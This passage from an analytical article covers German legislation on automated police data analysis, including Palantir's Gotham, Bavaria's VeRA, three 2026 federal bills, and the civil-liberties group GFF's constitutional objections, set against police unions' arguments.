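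Zöller's opinion supports Moini on the earlier question of how serious the intrusion is. The complaint cites him alongside Petri for the view that Article 61a permits serious interference with fundamental rights. Both were assessing the bill, but the Landtag made only minor changes before passing it.

### Where the case stands

The Federal Constitutional Court had apparently not ruled on the Bavarian complaint by early December 2026. An older case on the Bavarian police act may settle part of it first. The court heard that case on 7 and 8 July 2026. The hearing, announced in the Abendzeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Bayerns Polizeigesetz* (2026), covered preventive custody and the use of hand grenades as well as impending danger. Hong (2024) told the court in *Stellungnahme* that the complainants' lawyer had already extended the case to the current version of the law.

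According to the BDK's *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Polizeiaufgabengesetz Bayern* (2026), Article 11a itself was on the court's agenda. The judges heard the BDK, a detectives' union, and the RAV (2026), a lawyers' association that had interviewed lawyers and judges about how the police use their powers. A judgment against Article 11a would remove the impending danger threshold from VeRA's main ground and its property ground. If the court upholds the article as a general police power, Moini can still argue that impending danger is not enough to justify data analysis.

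## Plans for nationwide use and the GFF's objections

Under Bavaria's framework contract, the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) and the Federal Police, which guards borders, railways and airports, could also have ordered their own version of VeRA. In 2023 the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser of the Social Democrats, decided against this. The opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, tabled a motion in the Bundestag that November to reverse her decision. In its title, which the GFF cites in its overview, they presented the software as a matter of "ensuring the operational capacity of law enforcement agencies".

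Simone Ruf testified for the GFF on the motion in April 2024 and pointed out that the federal police authorities had no legal basis for such software. A contract for the software does not give the police permission to run it on people's data. A later bill in the same Bundestag would have given both authorities that permission, according to another GFF statement, but the power never became law.

The Länder kept pressing for a shared police analysis platform, and in March 2025 the Bundesrat, the chamber in which their governments sit, called for one. In June the interior ministers passed a resolution against structural influence by non-European states. Whether that rules out Palantir depends on whether US ownership is enough to count as structural influence or actual access to the data is required.

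Baden-Württemberg bought Gotham through the Bavarian contract without waiting for a shared platform, which spared it a tender of its own. Its Landtag passed the law allowing the police to use the software only after the purchase, in November 2025. Hesse had also bought first and legislated later. Buying first puts some pressure on a parliament, which then has to choose between passing a law and paying for software that nobody is allowed to use.

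### Three bills

Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU took over the federal interior ministry in 2025, and this time the government began with the legal basis. The ministry's first drafts date from 26 June 2025. They became public in July, and the cabinet was aiming for October, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), an association of computer scientists. That timetable slipped, and the next version of the main draft, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), is dated 9 March 2026. A companion draft deals with international terrorism.

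A third draft, written by the justice ministry, would add section 98d on biometric searches of the internet and section 98e on automated data analysis to the Code of Criminal Procedure (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, 2026).

The GFF commented on all three drafts on 2 April 2026. The table shows the analysis powers as the GFF describes them. "Wiretap list" means the offences for which investigators may tap a phone.

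| Provision | Who may analyse | Purpose | The GFF's objection to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKA Act, section 9b | BKA | Prosecuting offences on the wiretap list | Some of these offences are not serious enough |
| BKA Act, section 39b | BKA | Averting dangers from international terrorism | None specific to this provision |
| BKA Act, section 63c | BKA | Protecting people in the BKA's care | A person's individual conduct can be enough even without a link to terrorism, and the offences are too vague |
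| Federal Police Act, section 58b | Federal Police | Averting dangers within its remit | Individual conduct can be enough here too |
| Code of Criminal Procedure, section 98e | Police and prosecutors throughout Germany | Prosecuting offences on the wiretap list | Some of these offences are not serious enough |

Section 98e would probably have the greatest effect, because the Code of Criminal Procedure applies in all sixteen Länder. A police force could use analysis software to solve crimes even if its Landtag had never passed a law on the subject. It would still need a Land law to use the software to prevent crimes.

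The powers also differ in the data they cover. The BKA and the Federal Police could use any data they may access for their work. According to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), this includes information collected by intelligence services or other countries, as well as biometric data, photos, sound recordings and location data. Section 98e at least limits the data to a closed list, which the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) welcomes in its statement on the Code. But the list routinely includes case files and messages between police forces, and investigators could add seized evidence and the results of phone surveillance. The data would cover witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime.

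The draft does not specify who would order an analysis under section 98e, as WisteV (2026), an association for white-collar criminal law, pointed out. WisteV wants a judge to decide, and also criticises the lack of any requirement that the search be likely to find something. The German bar association, the Deutscher Anwaltverein, also calls for a judge's order, and wants to exclude digital evidence such as tapped calls and the contents of phones and mailboxes from the analysis. The government apparently did not adopt the proposal for a judge's order. Janique Brüning (2026) still listed its absence among the bill's faults in September, in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*.

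The GFF asks for regular checks by data protection officers, at least every two years and without a specific suspicion. Its list of changes to the analysis powers does not include a judge's order. This makes some sense, because a judge would see one application at a time and would hardly notice if the software kept drawing the wrong people into investigations.

### Searching the internet for a face

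Section 98d would let investigators compare biometric data, such as a photo of a face, with publicly available material on the internet. Public prosecutors would order the search, but investigators could order it themselves in urgent cases. Investigators could search for witnesses as well as suspects. They could not use live data. They would have to delete the data afterwards and notify the people concerned.

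The GFF doubts that this can work as drafted. Nobody can search the whole internet anew for every photo, so commercial face search engines build a database in advance. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and the draft itself rules out a permanent database. That leaves rather little to search, for example a public Facebook group. The GFF therefore suspects that the authorities will turn to companies abroad such as PimEyes, whose products it considers illegal in the EU. The interior ministry's drafts would expressly allow private providers outside the EU to run such searches, but only if providers in the EU could not do so with reasonable effort.

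Biometric searches would also supply more data for the analysis. The GFF argues against assessing either power on its own, because every new surveillance power adds sensitive records to the databases that the software searches.

### The statements of April 2026

In both statements, the GFF concludes that most of what the ministries propose is unconstitutional. Ruf is the named contact for both, and Moini did not sign them, so the arguments are the GFF's and not necessarily his in every detail.

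The GFF's argument about data and methods is similar to the one it made in Bavaria. The drafts do not restrict self-learning systems or other artificial intelligence, so the police could build profiles of individuals or try to predict crimes. Bavaria at least prohibits self-learning systems. Because of these methods and the breadth of the data, the GFF considers the analysis a serious intrusion, for which the 2023 ruling sets its highest threshold.

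That ruling has limited force for sections 9b and 98e, because it dealt with preventing crimes and these provisions are about prosecuting them. Here the GFF relies on a decision of 24 June 2025 on state spyware, in which the Federal Constitutional Court found that a considerable part of the wiretap list consists of offences that are not particularly serious. Since serious intrusions are permissible only to solve particularly serious offences, the GFF concludes that the list is too long for data analysis. This is a good argument, because the ministries chose a list that the court had found too broad for this level of intrusion less than a year earlier. To defend the list, they would have to show that the analysis is less intrusive than the GFF says, which will be difficult because the provisions set no limits on methods.

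The GFF proposes instead the shorter list of offences for which investigators may secretly search a computer. This is a little awkward, because Bavaria uses that list for its series ground, and Moini objects to it there, partly because it includes property crimes. The two positions can be reconciled, because Bavaria uses the list to decide when the police may act before a crime, while the federal provisions concern crimes already committed. The GFF also wants section 98e to require that the offence actually harmed a particularly weighty interest, and it describes its changes as a minimum. Still, the governments' lawyers may well cite the proposal against the GFF.

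The objection to "individual conduct" in the table concerns how the police infer a danger. In a 2016 judgment on the BKA, the court accepted that a person's behaviour can point to a future terrorist attack even if the police do not yet know what is planned. The GFF reads the judgment as limiting this reasoning to terrorism, which would explain why it has no specific complaint about the threshold in section 39b.

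Safeguards are the other large gap. Section 98e says that the authorities must ensure that discriminatory algorithms neither develop nor come into use. The GFF considers this too abstract to enforce and wants the law to oblige the administration to work out and publish concrete measures. These could include tests, rules on training data, and instructions for officers on how far to trust a result. Lena Rohrbach also finds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) that the bills leave discrimination, human control and legal remedies unresolved. The AI Act will not fill the gap soon. When the GFF wrote its statements, the Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2027 at the earliest.

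Another, less noticed provision in the interior ministry's drafts would let the BKA and the Federal Police use the personal data they hold to develop and test software and to train AI, and pass the data to private companies for this purpose. The drafts bar the use of material from bugged homes and searched computers for training AI, but not for developing or testing software. The GFF wants the provision on transfers to third parties deleted, and asks why a company could not do the work on the BKA's premises.

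### What investigators want

The detectives' union, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK, 2026), by contrast, expressly welcomes the interior ministry's drafts in its statement on them. Much of today's crime is digital and international, with tasks divided among different people, so the traces of a single group may be scattered over many files, each of which looks minor to the officer handling it.

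Suppose the police arrest a man with explosives near a railway station and find a phone number on him. The number appears in a drugs case in Hamburg. The suspect in that case once shared a flat with someone whose van is in a Bavarian accident report, and the van is now parked at another station. A detective who has to query each system separately may need days to find the van, if they think to check accident reports at all. Software that searches every system at once could find it in minutes. In its statement on section 98e, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (2026) says that searching by several criteria at the same time reveals complex connections, which matters most when a situation is developing quickly.

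Supporters can add that the police already hold the data and that an officer may read all of these files today. On this view, slow searching protects nobody's rights and only means that the police find the van too late. The BDK has also called Gotham the only working system, so waiting for a European alternative would mean going without a working system in the meantime.

The GFF replies that nobody has shown that the software works. Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia have used it for years, yet there are no statistics on its effectiveness or reliable figures on cases solved. It is fair to demand such evidence from a government that wants to extend the power to the whole country. The lack of evidence does not show that the software is useless, though, and statistics might miss benefits such as the one in the BDK's example of a fast-moving situation. A more serious problem for the BDK is that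 its best examples involve a bomb or an attack, while the wiretap list extends well beyond such cases. The GFF would accept simple automated matching and pure searches. In the invented case, these might be enough to find the phone number in Hamburg, but perhaps not the van.

### Would a European product help?

Much of the political dispute is about Palantir as a company. In January 2026 the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig of the Social Democrats, publicly opposed licensing its products. But her ministry's draft would allow the authorities to use Gotham. The federal government says it has not yet decided which software to buy for the BKA and the Federal Police.

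The GFF worries that private suppliers' staff could gain access to police data or manipulate it, and that a company with a near monopoly could dictate prices and terms. In its view, buying the software as a stopgap would not avoid this, because switching becomes harder the longer the police use it. If the supplier is outside Europe, it is also uncertain whether Germany could enforce its data protection rules after a leak. The GFF wants the law to require that the authorities can inspect the source code before the software goes into use and again before every update. Bavaria had Fraunhofer review VeRA's code, which meets the first half of that demand, but a single review cannot cover later versions.

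Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, describes two shifts of power, one from citizens to the state and the other from the state to private companies (Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*). Kelber calls for open systems that outsiders can check and that are subject only to European law. Because this would deal only with the second shift, Kelber also wants clear red lines for what the police may do.

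North Rhine-Westphalia's choice of Celonis, a Munich company, is the first real test of the BDK's claim that Gotham is the only option, but the new system has not yet been proven in police work. Celonis would remove the GFF's concern about a non-European supplier but leave most of its other concerns. It is still a private company, and the GFF would prefer public software, perhaps developed by several European states together. More importantly, the GFF's constitutional objections concern the data, the methods and the thresholds, not the supplier. Brüning's further point, that the technology increasingly helps determine which patterns count as suspicious, would also apply to any supplier's software.

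Jonas Botta's objection to the permanent pool goes further than the GFF's statements. If Botta is right that merging the data is itself a serious intrusion, changing the supplier or limiting officers to simple searches would not address it. Even the GFF's minimum changes might not be enough, since they set no limits on the pool itself. But merging databases beforehand makes a fast search across them much easier. A court that followed Botta would not necessarily prohibit the pool, but legislatures would have to decide whose records belong in it and for how long, which they have mostly avoided so far.

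### How far the bills have got

In spring 2026, the government sent the bill on the Code of Criminal Procedure to the Bundesrat, which had until 12 June to respond. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) still contained both new sections. By the package's first reading in the Bundestag in July, opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures against it. They also brought a papier-mâché figure of Dobrindt that jumped out of a cardboard box with a large surveillance camera (Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*).

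The interior committee scheduled a public hearing on all three bills for 21 September, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). The agenda also included a motion by the Greens on modern policing and one by the Left Party against biometric mass recognition. On 25 September, the Bundestag passed a reform of the Federal Police Act at the second attempt, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). This was a separate bill and did not determine whether the other three would pass.

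On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a short report on the government's answer to a question from the far-right AfD, still described the analysis powers as planned. All three bills were apparently awaiting a final vote in early December.

Nobody can challenge the federal plans with a constitutional complaint until they become law. In June 2026 the GFF listed no complaint against a federal analysis power or against Baden-Württemberg's new law. The deadline for challenging that law directly should expire around the end of 2026, as in North Rhine-Westphalia.
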